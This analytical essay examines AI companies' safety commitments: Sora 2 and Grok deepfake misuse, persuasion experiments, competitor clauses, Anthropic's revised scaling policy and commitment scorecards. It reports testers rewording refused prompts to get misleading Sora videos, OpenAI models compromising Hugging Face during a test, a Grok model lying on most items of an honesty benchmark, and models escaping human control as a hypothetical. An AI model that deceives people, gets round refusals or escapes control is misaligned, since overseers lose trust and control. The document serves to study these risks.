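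Regulation later led OpenAI to address the subject again, in a weaker form. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with European and Californian rules, includes "harmful manipulation" among four systemic risks and mentions election interference as an example. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of the other three before release, but it calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and still prefers to rely mostly on monitoring after release. The framework has detailed tiers for cyberattacks and weapons but none for manipulation, so it doesn't specify when a model would be too manipulative to launch.

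### Sora 2

On September 30, 2025, OpenAI released Sora 2 with an app for sharing short clips, which let consumers make the kind of fake video Pichai had predicted. People downloaded the app a million times in five days. OpenAI wanted some of the attention, and perhaps the advertising money, that went to TikTok, YouTube and Instagram, according to AP (2026). Meta had launched its own feed of AI videos five days before Sora 2 came out. That was too recent for OpenAI to have built Sora 2 in response, but the two companies were clearly after the same audience.

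When OpenAI released Sora 2, it acknowledged that the model could produce "misleading generations." It added a visible moving watermark and hidden data about each video's origin, and it barred depictions of public figures who hadn't consented. Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025), in *OpenAI's Sora*, tested these safeguards for NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online. They asked Sora for a video of each of 20 such claims that had spread recently, leaving out those centered on named officials. If Sora refused, they reworded the request up to twice.

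In NewsGuard's test, Sora made convincing videos for 16 of 20 false claims, 11 of them on the first try. One showed a Moldovan election official destroying pro-Russian ballots. Sora made videos for all five claims that came from Russian influence operations. A free online tool removed the watermark in about four minutes, leaving only some blurring. Because the test covered just 20 claims, the 80% success rate is a rough estimate, and the true rate for similar claims could easily be 60% or 90%. The test didn't measure whether anyone would believe the videos. But NewsGuard also found three other Sora videos, supposedly of police detaining left-wing protesters, that drew millions of views. Many viewers seemed to believe them despite the watermark.

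Some safeguards improved. On October 10, NewsGuard's analysts got a video of a man resembling Ukraine's president by asking for "Ukraine's wartime chief." The same request failed on October 15 and 16. But AP reported that OpenAI restricted videos of Michael Jackson, Martin Luther King Jr. and other dead celebrities only after their families' estates and an actors' union protested. These restrictions protected people who had lawyers and public sympathy, while viewers who might believe an invented news report had no comparable advocates.

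The Decoder reported that in a later NewsGuard test, OpenAI's ChatGPT failed to identify 92.5% of fake videos made with Sora. Grok missed 95% and Gemini 78%.

OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was closing the Sora app. MaltaToday's *OpenAI pulls Sora video app over deepfake concerns* attributes the closure to deepfakes in its headline, but also reports that OpenAI cited a shift toward business tools. *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator, civil society critiques lack of redress* (Field, 2026) reports that OpenAI also dropped plans to put video generation in ChatGPT and ended a $1 billion deal with Disney. A company worried only about deepfakes could have tightened the rules and kept the product. These wider cuts look more like a decision about where to spend money, so they are weak evidence of how OpenAI weighs disinformation against growth.

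### Grok's image edits

In late December 2025, a few months after Sora's launch, many people began using xAI's chatbot Grok to undress strangers in photographs posted on X. They asked it to put women, and sometimes children, in bikinis or less. Researchers cited by Bloomberg counted up to 6,700 undressed images an hour, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). The research group AI Forensics studied material from the last week of the year and found that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire," and that 81% of these people appeared to be women, Computer Weekly reported.

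Taylor Wessing relayed reports that the surge came from a "spicy mode" for Grok's image and video generators, and noted that Grok, unlike Sora and Google's Veo, seemed to have no safeguards against intimate images. The danger was foreseeable, since xAI's rivals already blocked such requests. xAI had apparently decided to offer what they wouldn't. This competitive pressure differs from the pressure to launch quickly, because a company can attract some users by having fewer safeguards.

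X first blamed its users. *UK media watchdog opens formal investigation into X* (Cress and McMahon, 2026) reported that when the BBC asked about the images, the company pointed to a statement about people who used or prompted Grok. X then restricted image generation to paying subscribers. The Week's *Why X could face UK ban over Grok deepfake nudes* reported that the British prime minister's office said this turned "the creation of unlawful images into a premium service," but also proved X could move quickly when it wanted to. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok.

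Ofcom (2026), Britain's online safety regulator, opened a formal investigation of X on January 12. It can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. Two days later, xAI restricted image editing for all users, according to Reuters' *UK regulator says its X deepfake probe will continue* (2026). Newswav reported that X also said it would stop people from generating images of real people in underwear or similar clothing wherever this was illegal, and that Musk seemed to blame "adversarial hacking." Ofcom welcomed the changes but continued its investigation. In February, Ofcom also had to explain the limits of the Online Safety Act for AI chatbots, which Parliament had given little thought to when it wrote the law.

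The most effective restriction came within about ten days of Ofcom's first contact with X on January 5. Several governments were applying pressure at the same time, so the restriction can't be attributed to Ofcom alone. But X limited its promise to places where the images were illegal, which suggests that the law mattered more to the company than the harm did.

### How much harm there has been

Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) have since tested Altman's worry about one-on-one persuasion in three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement and talked about it with one of 19 AI models, which tried to change their minds. On average, a conversation moved people by about 9 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. The most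 persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moved them by about 16 points. More than a third of the effect remained a month later.

Hawley had been especially concerned about models that know each voter's personal data, but in these experiments, tailoring arguments to the individual added little. Extra training for persuasion made a model up to 51% more persuasive, and the right instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive, mostly because they led the model to give more facts and figures. The same methods also made the models less accurate, and in the most persuasive setup, about 30% of the checkable claims were inaccurate. Training a model to persuade may therefore lead it to produce disinformation even if no one intended that.

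Conversations with AI models changed opinions about candidates less in the United States than in Canada or Poland. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025), about 2,300 Americans talked to a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward him. Similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland produced shifts of around 10 points. The 3.9-point shift toward Harris was still larger than the usual effect of a political advertisement.

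In both studies, researchers paid people to have a political conversation with a chatbot. A real campaign has to find voters who will do this voluntarily, and its opponents can use chatbots too. This may be why the large effects in experiments haven't produced an obvious change in election results.

The predictions about 2024 do look overstated. The Brennan Center found no direct evidence that AI disinformation had changed the outcome of any major election. Kapoor and Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists, looked at 78 election deepfakes from 2024 and found that about half weren't meant to deceive anyone. Most of the deceptive ones could have been made cheaply without AI. The Brennan Center still argues that the threat is "far from overstated," because AI is improving and has already polluted public debate, for example through robocalls that imitated a candidate's voice. These positions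 are closer than they sound. The fakes of 2024 probably added little to the lies already in circulation, but Sora 2 hadn't been released yet, and few voters were getting their political information from chatbots.

The companies' own reports on misuse describe many attempts at political deception but, so far, few large successes. In October 2024 OpenAI said it had disrupted more than 20 operations that year and had seen none that used its models to build a viral audience. Anthropic reported in 2025 that a firm selling political influence had used Claude to run more than 100 fake personas on social media. The firm used Claude to write the personas' posts and to decide when each persona should like or share someone else's. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their posts went viral.

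Fraud seems to be a better use of the technology, since a scammer needs only a few victims. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network that targeted American men in their 40s who worked in medicine, starting with replies to their posts about golf. Scammers used ChatGPT to make their messages more engaging and more like a native speaker's. OpenAI can ban such customers and publish what they did, but it can't see what they do next with a model like DeepSeek's, which anyone can run privately. Each company also decides which cases to publish. The reports are good evidence that certain kinds of misuse happen, but poor evidence of how common they are.

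### Why leaders make these admissions

Altman and Pichai were right about the kinds of misuse that would follow, though probably too pessimistic about 2024. They may have meant what they said. Altman also volunteered that OpenAI's model made things up, which a company would be unlikely to stress in an advertisement. Pichai admitted the same of Bard, but only when the interviewer asked. Dario Amodei kept giving warnings after they had become less popular. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) complained that politicians had turned from the risks of AI to its opportunities while the world had come "considerably closer to real danger." He had less to gain from this in Washington than he would have had in 2023, although a reputation for caution still helps Anthropic recruit.

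A warning can also prepare the public to blame someone else. Altman talked about developers with fewer safety limits, and told the senators that people who use a tool share responsibility with the company that makes it. That is true, but X said the same about Grok. A public warning can offer a company some legal protection, but it also helps prove that the company could foresee the harm.

Some critics hear these warnings as boasts, since a model that could swing an election must be impressive. Altman himself has accused Anthropic of marketing through fear. If marketing were the whole explanation, leaders would warn mostly around launches, and mostly about dangers that make their models sound powerful. Altman in March 2023 and Pichai in April did speak around launches, but Altman also warned about hallucinations, which make a model sound unreliable.

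Senator Dick Durbin was struck that large companies had come to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them." The rules they asked for would have suited them fairly well. Altman proposed licenses for the most capable models, which OpenAI could afford more easily than a new competitor could. IBM, which sells AI to other businesses, wanted the government to regulate particular uses rather than the technology itself. By March 2025, OpenAI was asking the White House for relief from state AI laws. It may have wanted a single national rule all along, or it may have been more willing to support regulation when regulation was unlikely.

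These motives can easily coexist, and more interviews can't separate them, though internal records would help. If Altman was as worried as he said, OpenAI's budgets and launch plans from 2023 should show people and time assigned to the problem before the next release. Lobbying records could show whether a company defended the parts of a bill that would have constrained its own products, or only those that would have constrained others.

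Outsiders can already see whether a company restricts its product before or after a public backlash. In 2024, OpenAI refused hundreds of thousands of requests for pictures of candidates before any scandal forced it to. The refusals annoyed some users but did the company little harm. With Sora 2, it let users make videos of dead people saying things they never said until the families objected.

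## Safety commitments that depend on what rivals do

OpenAI gave up little by refusing to make pictures of candidates, but a company that holds back a whole model could fall behind its rivals. Companies have therefore had to decide whether their safety promises should still apply when a rival is less careful. By 2026, several companies' safety frameworks included competitor clauses, which let a company relax a commitment because of what its rivals have done.

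### Promises made before the frameworks

OpenAI made the earliest well-known promise about rivals in its Charter of April 2018. It promised that if another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI worried that the last stage of building AGI could become a race without time for adequate precautions. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

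In the 2013 race model's terms, OpenAI promised to have no enmity toward a careful leader, which would let that leader take every precaution. But OpenAI kept the right to decide whether a rival was careful enough and close enough to building AGI, and a company can easily find reasons to say no after years of competing with that rival. OpenAI doesn't appear to have ever invoked the clause.

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to test major new models before release with the help of outside experts, share information about risks with governments and each other, protect unreleased model weights and publicly report their models' abilities and limitations. These promises had no exception for what rivals did, but a company could keep them and still release a model after finding and reporting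 something alarming in its tests.

The sixteen companies that made the Seoul commitments in May 2024 agreed to publish safety frameworks before a summit in Paris the following February. They also promised to hold back models that exceeded their risk limits, which was stricter than anything in the White House commitments. Like those commitments, the promise had no exception based on what rivals did. But each company chose its own limits and wrote its own framework, so it could add such an exception there.

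### Competitor clauses in company frameworks

OpenAI included a detailed competitor clause in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the same version that dropped persuasion. The framework requires safeguards for a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area before OpenAI deploys it, and for a model with "Critical" capability even while OpenAI is developing it. OpenAI may lower these requirements if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has produced such a model without comparable safeguards. It must also meet three conditions:

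- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 99% of requests for help with biological weapons, and a rival releases an equally capable model that blocks only 60%. OpenAI could drop to 70% if it announced the change and concluded that people seeking such help would use the rival's model anyway. It could not drop to 50%, which is below the rival's rate.

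OpenAI also considers rivals in its ordinary safety reviews. Before a release, its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, advises the company's leaders on whether the safeguards are good enough. The group considers, among other factors, the risk that other companies' models already pose. The three conditions don't apply to this judgment, so a careless rival could affect OpenAI's standards without OpenAI formally invoking the clause. The company promises to publish its reasons for major releases, but it may redact or summarize them.

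Google DeepMind said in its February 2025 framework that some safeguards benefit society much less unless all relevant developers adopt them, and that Google's own use of them might depend on what others did. Meta's framework, published the same month, could have a similar effect even without a separate clause about rivals. Meta promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of the catastrophic scenarios in the framework. If a rival's model already made the scenario possible, Meta's model might not count as uniquely enabling it.

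xAI, now SpaceXAI, set numerical limits in August 2025. For example, its models were to answer fewer than 1 in 20 requests on restricted subjects such as biological weapons. A fixed limit doesn't become easier to meet when a rival releases something worse, though the company can still change the number.

The first version of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had a very narrow competitor clause. According to GovAI, this 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency," such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help stop it. The second version, in October 2024, extended the clause to any developer that had passed or was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said that in such a case it would also make a serious effort to persuade the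 US government to act.

Both clauses resemble a 2023 proposal by METR, which Holden Karnofsky reproduces in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of these policies before he joined Anthropic. METR suggested that a company might continue despite the danger if it had exhausted other ways of stopping its rivals. The company would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. OpenAI, however, may use its clause only after concluding that lower safeguards would add no meaningful risk. A company that wants to proceed will find it much easier to reach that conclusion than to admit that its work is no longer safe.

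### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels." This implied that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. The company removed that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026.

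Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that Anthropic wouldn't help anyone by stopping training models while its competitors raced ahead. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if careful companies paused and others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

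Anthropic (2026) also described problems with the old policy when it announced the change. The company had hoped that when a model reached a dangerous level of capability, the evidence would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the evidence was ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial left the question open, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

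Some of the safeguards Anthropic expected to need later also looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. The research institute RAND has described a level of security that would stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hackers. RAND says this level is not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, worried most about how the old policy affected Anthropic's judgment. If staff concluded that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the company might have to pause, which would be very damaging and bring little public benefit. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He didn't think the company had made unreasonable decisions as a result, but he expected the pressure to grow.

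He also said that the rewrite was mainly meant to fix design flaws, not to respond to new danger or a recent loss of hope in regulation. But the flaw he describes comes largely from competition. Because other developers would have carried on, pausing would have been very damaging and would have helped the public little. That pressure gave Anthropic a reason for the change even without a particular launch by a rival.

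### What Anthropic promised instead

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, protecting model weights from theft by most state-backed hackers is now a recommendation for the industry. Besides its unilateral promise on chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic made three promises that depend on what competitors do. The first two apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate AI research or double the pace of progress.

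| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
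| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Neither promise to delay applies if the race is close and even one serious competitor is careless, or if Anthropic can't tell how careful its competitors are. Yet when Anthropic rewrote the policy, it was preparing for a close race with a careless competitor.

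In exchange, Anthropic promised a risk report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significant additional risks. Unlike a system card, the report has to assess the overall level of risk and explain why Anthropic believes the benefits justify it. If a model is dangerous, Anthropic has to say so, even if it thinks the model adds little to the danger from other companies' models.

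If Anthropic believes that risk across the industry is high and justifies going ahead by comparing itself with competitors, it must also describe how its models and safeguards compare with theirs, how this affected its decision, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Outside experts must review a report if it covers a highly capable model and the company has removed information that a reader would need to judge the risk.

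Anthropic also began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of nonbinding safety goals on which it grades itself. Karnofsky argues that an ambitious but achievable public goal motivates a company better than an impossible requirement. He credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with biological weapons, because many departments had to work on a goal that management had publicly endorsed.

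By April 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had met two of the roadmap's goals by launching several ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. These are real steps, but starting a research project is much easier than making a model secure, so they are weak evidence of how Anthropic will handle a goal that conflicts with a launch.

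### What the critics said

Many critics were less upset by the new policy itself than by its departure from what they thought Anthropic had promised. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that the company was abandoning many commitments, including one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. He pointed out that Karnofsky had not worked at Anthropic when it made those commitments.

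A commenter on Karnofsky's post said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy would keep the company from backing out later. Another said that people had relied on the promise when making career decisions. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what, and that he had always expected major changes to such a new kind of policy. The old document partly supports both sides, because Anthropic put the promise to keep risks acceptable in the opening summary and put an exception, for cases where rivals were careless, in a footnote.

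One commenter argued that the company's power to rewrite its own rules was a more basic problem. Anthropic's leaders could change the policy if they didn't think pausing was a good idea, so he argued that their view of pausing was the condition that mattered most. Another noted that those leaders stood to become very rich when the company went public, as it did that November. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI companies, wrote that he would have felt betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy, according to the LessWrong copy of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

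City AM's headline, *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*, overstated the policy change, because Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards and weakened only its promises about future ones. Researchers at GovAI, who made this point, disliked the change at first but came to see it more favorably. They had always doubted that Anthropic would really pause, and thought admitting this was better than leaving in place a promise it wouldn't honor. They still worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without publishing anything like Anthropic's risk reports.

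GovAI also thought Anthropic could have promised more without falling behind, for instance by guaranteeing minimum spending or staff for its safety goals, or by requiring the board to approve the release of very capable models. The researchers argued that if the main problem is that no company can be careful alone, Anthropic should be doing more to get laws that bind all AI companies.

These criticisms are stronger than the complaint that Anthropic should simply have kept its promise. Rivals make it harder for a company to pause, but they don't stop it from setting a minimum safety budget or lobbying for regulation.

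### Later changes at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July without changing the three promises in the table. In April, it added that it remained free to pause in other circumstances and "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. Readers had noticed that the February text could suggest otherwise, although Anthropic could pause whether or not the policy said so. Later that month, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

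Anthropic also changed its definition of a highly capable model, which determines when its promises to delay apply. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), AI tools that only offset a slowdown from other causes do not count as the required acceleration. For example, if progress would have fallen to half its usual pace without AI, and AI tools doubled it, the overall pace would stay the same and Anthropic would have no clear reason to expect progress to take off. A model that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost would still qualify. This is a defensible way to identify runaway progress, but it also means that Anthropic could come to depend heavily on AI researchers before either promise to delay takes effect.

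The July revision also narrowed Anthropic's February promise to share complete risk reports with all staff who had regular security clearance. The company now promises to share them with at least 200 employees, and the rest of the cleared staff get a version with minimal redactions. It cited its growth and the sensitivity of some information. But it had presented wide access as a safeguard, since employees could object if the public version hid too much.

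OpenAI has been slower to revise its framework. In May 2026, when it published its plan for complying with Californian and European law, OpenAI still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, OpenAI said on August 18 that it was rewriting the document, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical.

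OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, describes two recent warnings. During a test in July, some of OpenAI's models compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Early evidence also suggested that Astra, the model whose release OpenAI was delaying, might have Critical hacking abilities. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% to its computing costs.

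On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level, the first OpenAI model to do so. In its 2025 framework, the company had written that it expected to update the document before any model reached that level. OpenAI apparently didn't do so, though the statement was not a promise.

OpenAI seems not to have published a rewritten framework by early December. On November 18, it published safeguards for research, internal use and external release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. OpenAI said that it trains models without internet access and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. These measures may become part of the new framework. Until OpenAI replaces the 2025 version, that version's competitor clause covers Critical models, including Astra.

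### If a rival has already created the danger

Companies use roughly the same argument to justify these clauses. It has four premises:

1. A rival has a model with a dangerous ability and weaker safeguards, or soon will.
2. Anyone who wants to misuse that ability can use the rival's model, so holding back adds little safety.
3. A company that holds back loses customers, staff and money, and with them its influence over how others develop AI.
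4. The company would use that influence to reduce risk by more than its own release increases it.

If all four premises are true, a company that cares only about reducing risk should go ahead. OpenAI's clause relies mainly on the first two, while Anthropic's explanation of version 3.0 relies on all four.

The first premise is a factual claim that a company may struggle to check. Anthropic couldn't say with confidence whether its own models had crossed some thresholds, and it knows much less about a competitor's unreleased models. OpenAI's requirement of rigorous confirmation is important because a company that acts on rumors may lower its standards to match a rival that was actually being careful.

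The second premise is most convincing for misuse of models that anyone can get. If a terrorist can already download a model that explains how to make a weapon, a second model with the same ability may not help them much more. The premise is less convincing when access to the first model is limited or when the second is better or easier to use.

The argument that a rival already poses the same risk fails for accidents in which a model itself causes the harm. Suppose two companies each have a model with an independent 1% chance of escaping human control. The chance that at least one escapes is 1.99%, almost twice the risk from one model. Stolen weights raise a similar problem, because each company that builds a dangerous model gives thieves another company to steal from. OpenAI's clause nevertheless covers all the company's main categories of risk, including AI that improves itself, though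 a strict reading of the clause's condition about overall risk would rule out most uses in that category.

Holding back might also change what rivals do. GovAI's researchers thought that a pause by Anthropic would have credibly signaled danger and could have prompted others to act. Karnofsky expects that most people would see a pause as a false alarm while the evidence remains ambiguous. He also thinks some companies close behind the leaders, which he doesn't name, would treat it as an opportunity. In the two-company game, those companies face such a small penalty that they gain by rushing whatever their rival does. If he's right, one company's restraint would accomplish little until regulators or customers raised the penalty.

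The claims about influence are the hardest to test, because almost any company can believe that the world is better off with it in the lead. If Anthropic ever uses this argument, it would have to describe in its risk reports what it had done to promote regulation. That could provide some evidence, but Anthropic would still be judging the value of its own influence.

### Six small additions

Decisions that each look reasonable may together create an unreasonable risk. Suppose AI carries a 1% risk of catastrophe each year. Several companies then make six releases between them, and each release adds half a percentage point. Before each one, the company compares the risk it would add with the existing risk, decides the addition is small, and goes ahead. After six releases, the annual risk is 4%. If it stayed there for ten years, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 34%, compared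 with about 10% at the original level.

If companies judge each added risk relative to the existing risk, the test becomes easier to pass as the existing risk grows. The first release increases the existing risk by half, but the sixth, which raises it from 3.5% to 4%, increases it by only a seventh.

The risk can keep rising in this way because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. A limit on the total risk would prevent that. If the limit were 2%, for example, the first two releases would pass and the third would fail. But someone would have to add up the risk from every company and decide who could add any risk still allowed under the limit, which no single company can do.

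Each company could instead count all the risk it has added since a fixed date. If two companies each had an allowance of one percentage point, they would both stop after two releases, and the annual risk would be 3%. That is better than 4%, but every new company would add another allowance.

Companies already use fixed baselines for some purposes. Since May 2026, Anthropic has judged whether a model could replace scarce weapons experts by comparing it with a world that has only the AI models of 2023, so newer models from rivals don't make the ability look ordinary. OpenAI uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline when deciding which risks to track. But its competitor clause has no fixed baseline for judging whether weaker safeguards would meaningfully increase the overall risk.

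OpenAI's promise to remain safer than a careless rival prevents one kind of race to the bottom. Two companies that make the same promise can't keep undercutting each other, because neither can lower its safeguards to the other's level. But both can lower their safeguards to just above those of the least careful developer with a comparable model. If that developer publishes its model's weights, both companies can keep citing the model for years to justify weaker safeguards.

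Anthropic's risk reports would at least show the total risk rising with each release. A company required to publish both the total risk and its own small share would have to report a total of 4% after the sixth release, although Anthropic's policy would not automatically stop it from making a seventh.

### Promises that pull rivals up

A promise to be careful if rivals are careful has the same effect as a promise to be careful unless a rival rushes, but only when companies can see exactly what the others are doing. When they are unsure, the two promises lead to different behavior. Under OpenAI's clause, the company keeps its safeguards until it can confirm that a rival is careless. Under Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors, the company has to delay only if it has strong evidence that all of them are careful. As GovAI observed, Anthropic used to start from a high standard that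 it could lower if rivals were careless, and now starts from a lower one that it can raise if rivals are careful.

This difference matters more as the number of competitors grows. Suppose Anthropic has five serious competitors, and each has an independent 80% chance of providing strong evidence that it is careful. The chance that all five do so is only about 33%.

Anthropic's approach has the advantage of giving competitors a reason to prove that they are safe. If all of them can show that they have contained the risk, Anthropic has to match them or stop, so they needn't worry about losing customers to a less careful Anthropic. OpenAI's clause gives rivals a weaker incentive, since OpenAI intends to keep its safeguards unless it can show that its rivals are careless.

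Anthropic's promise to copy better safeguards could also raise standards, even if some competitors are careless. If Google found a cheap way to stop people from misusing its models, Anthropic would have to make a serious effort to match it. But the promise covers only safeguards that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, and the company doesn't have to delay a release while it catches up. The promise can therefore spread inexpensive improvements, but it does little to spread precautions that would cost a company weeks of sales.

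Companies would need to see enough of each other's work to trust it before taking expensive precautions. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to place inside their companies could provide some of the evidence, but only if competitors see their findings and every serious competitor lets evaluators in too.

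## Whether commitments are kept, and whether competition explains the failures

Most of the evidence about whether AI companies keep their promises is private, which is a problem for outsiders and rival companies alike. Researchers and campaigners have scored the companies, mainly by reading what the companies publish, and have found many promises that were broken or only partly kept. It is harder to find out why. Competition is one of several plausible causes, and companies have an interest in blaming it.

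### Scoring the White House commitments

The most detailed study is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It splits the eight White House commitments, which sixteen companies had made by July 2024, into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For example, two indicators cover the promise to encourage outsiders to report flaws: whether the company offers bounties or prizes, and whether its existing bug bounty program covers AI systems. A company earned a point if its own public documents, as of December 31, 2024, showed that it met the indicator.

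Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 75.6%. They would have agreed on about half if they had answered at random with the same share of yeses. So even careful readers often differed over what the promises required or whether a document was good enough. The whole team discussed the disagreements and chose the final scores.

OpenAI did best, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83.3%. Anthropic scored 80.0%, Google 76.7%, Microsoft 73.3%, and Amazon and Meta 66.7% each. IBM came next with 53.3%, which was also the average, and Apple was last with 13.3%.

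Companies did worst at showing that they protected their model weights. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, and the average was about 17%. They also did badly on reporting of flaws by outsiders, where the average was 34.4% and eight companies scored zero. The highest average, 92.2%, was for labeling AI-generated images and audio, but companies that made neither got those points automatically. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps advertise them. OpenAI lost points for not showing that it reported its models' limitations or gave its trust and safety teams enough resources or authority.

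A company could score zero in this study without breaking a commitment, because a zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that the company kept it. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, and publishing detailed descriptions of security may help thieves. The scoring can also be too generous. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organizations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

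Wang and colleagues also ignored leaks and journalism, so they could not mark OpenAI down for rushing its tests of GPT-4o. Their scores mostly measure disclosure, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) warns that frontier developers are disclosing less. A company's score could therefore fall in a repeat of the study even if the company tested its models as carefully as before.

### The Seoul deadline and the AI Safety Index

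The Seoul commitments are easier to check because they set a deadline of February 2025 for publishing safety frameworks. Days after the deadline, the Midas Project reported that most of the companies, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully kept their commitments, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). Some were only late, and by November the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with frameworks, more than twice as many as at the start of the year.

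xAI's first draft consisted largely of placeholders, and it published a fuller version in August 2025, six months late. That version barred the release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9%. The company said the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding, as Gallagher reported. She argued that a dishonest model may be more dangerous when it acts on its own, as coding models often do. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%.

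Two of the Seoul signatories, Mistral and the Chinese developer Z.ai, still had no framework in mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). For the July edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to June 3. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

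These grades measure the quality of a company's practices, so a company could keep all its promises and still fail if those promises were weak. Small changes in grades between editions mean little. OpenAI fell from a C+ and xAI from a D, but the institute had added two indicators, on safety incidents and military work, and xAI had, for the first time, not answered its survey. Candor can also make a company look worse. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how outside testing related to its internal use of a model, and it admitted that the testers finished only after staff had been using the model widely.

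The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board." Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral complained that the grades penalize companies that publish their models' weights. These objections are reason to distrust the exact grades, but they don't affect the finding about pauses much, since anyone can check it by comparing the old and new frameworks.

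### Promises with legal force

Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers in California to follow the frameworks they publish. The first public accusation of a violation came within six weeks. On February 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for cybersecurity. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the Midas Project's complaint that this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have them.

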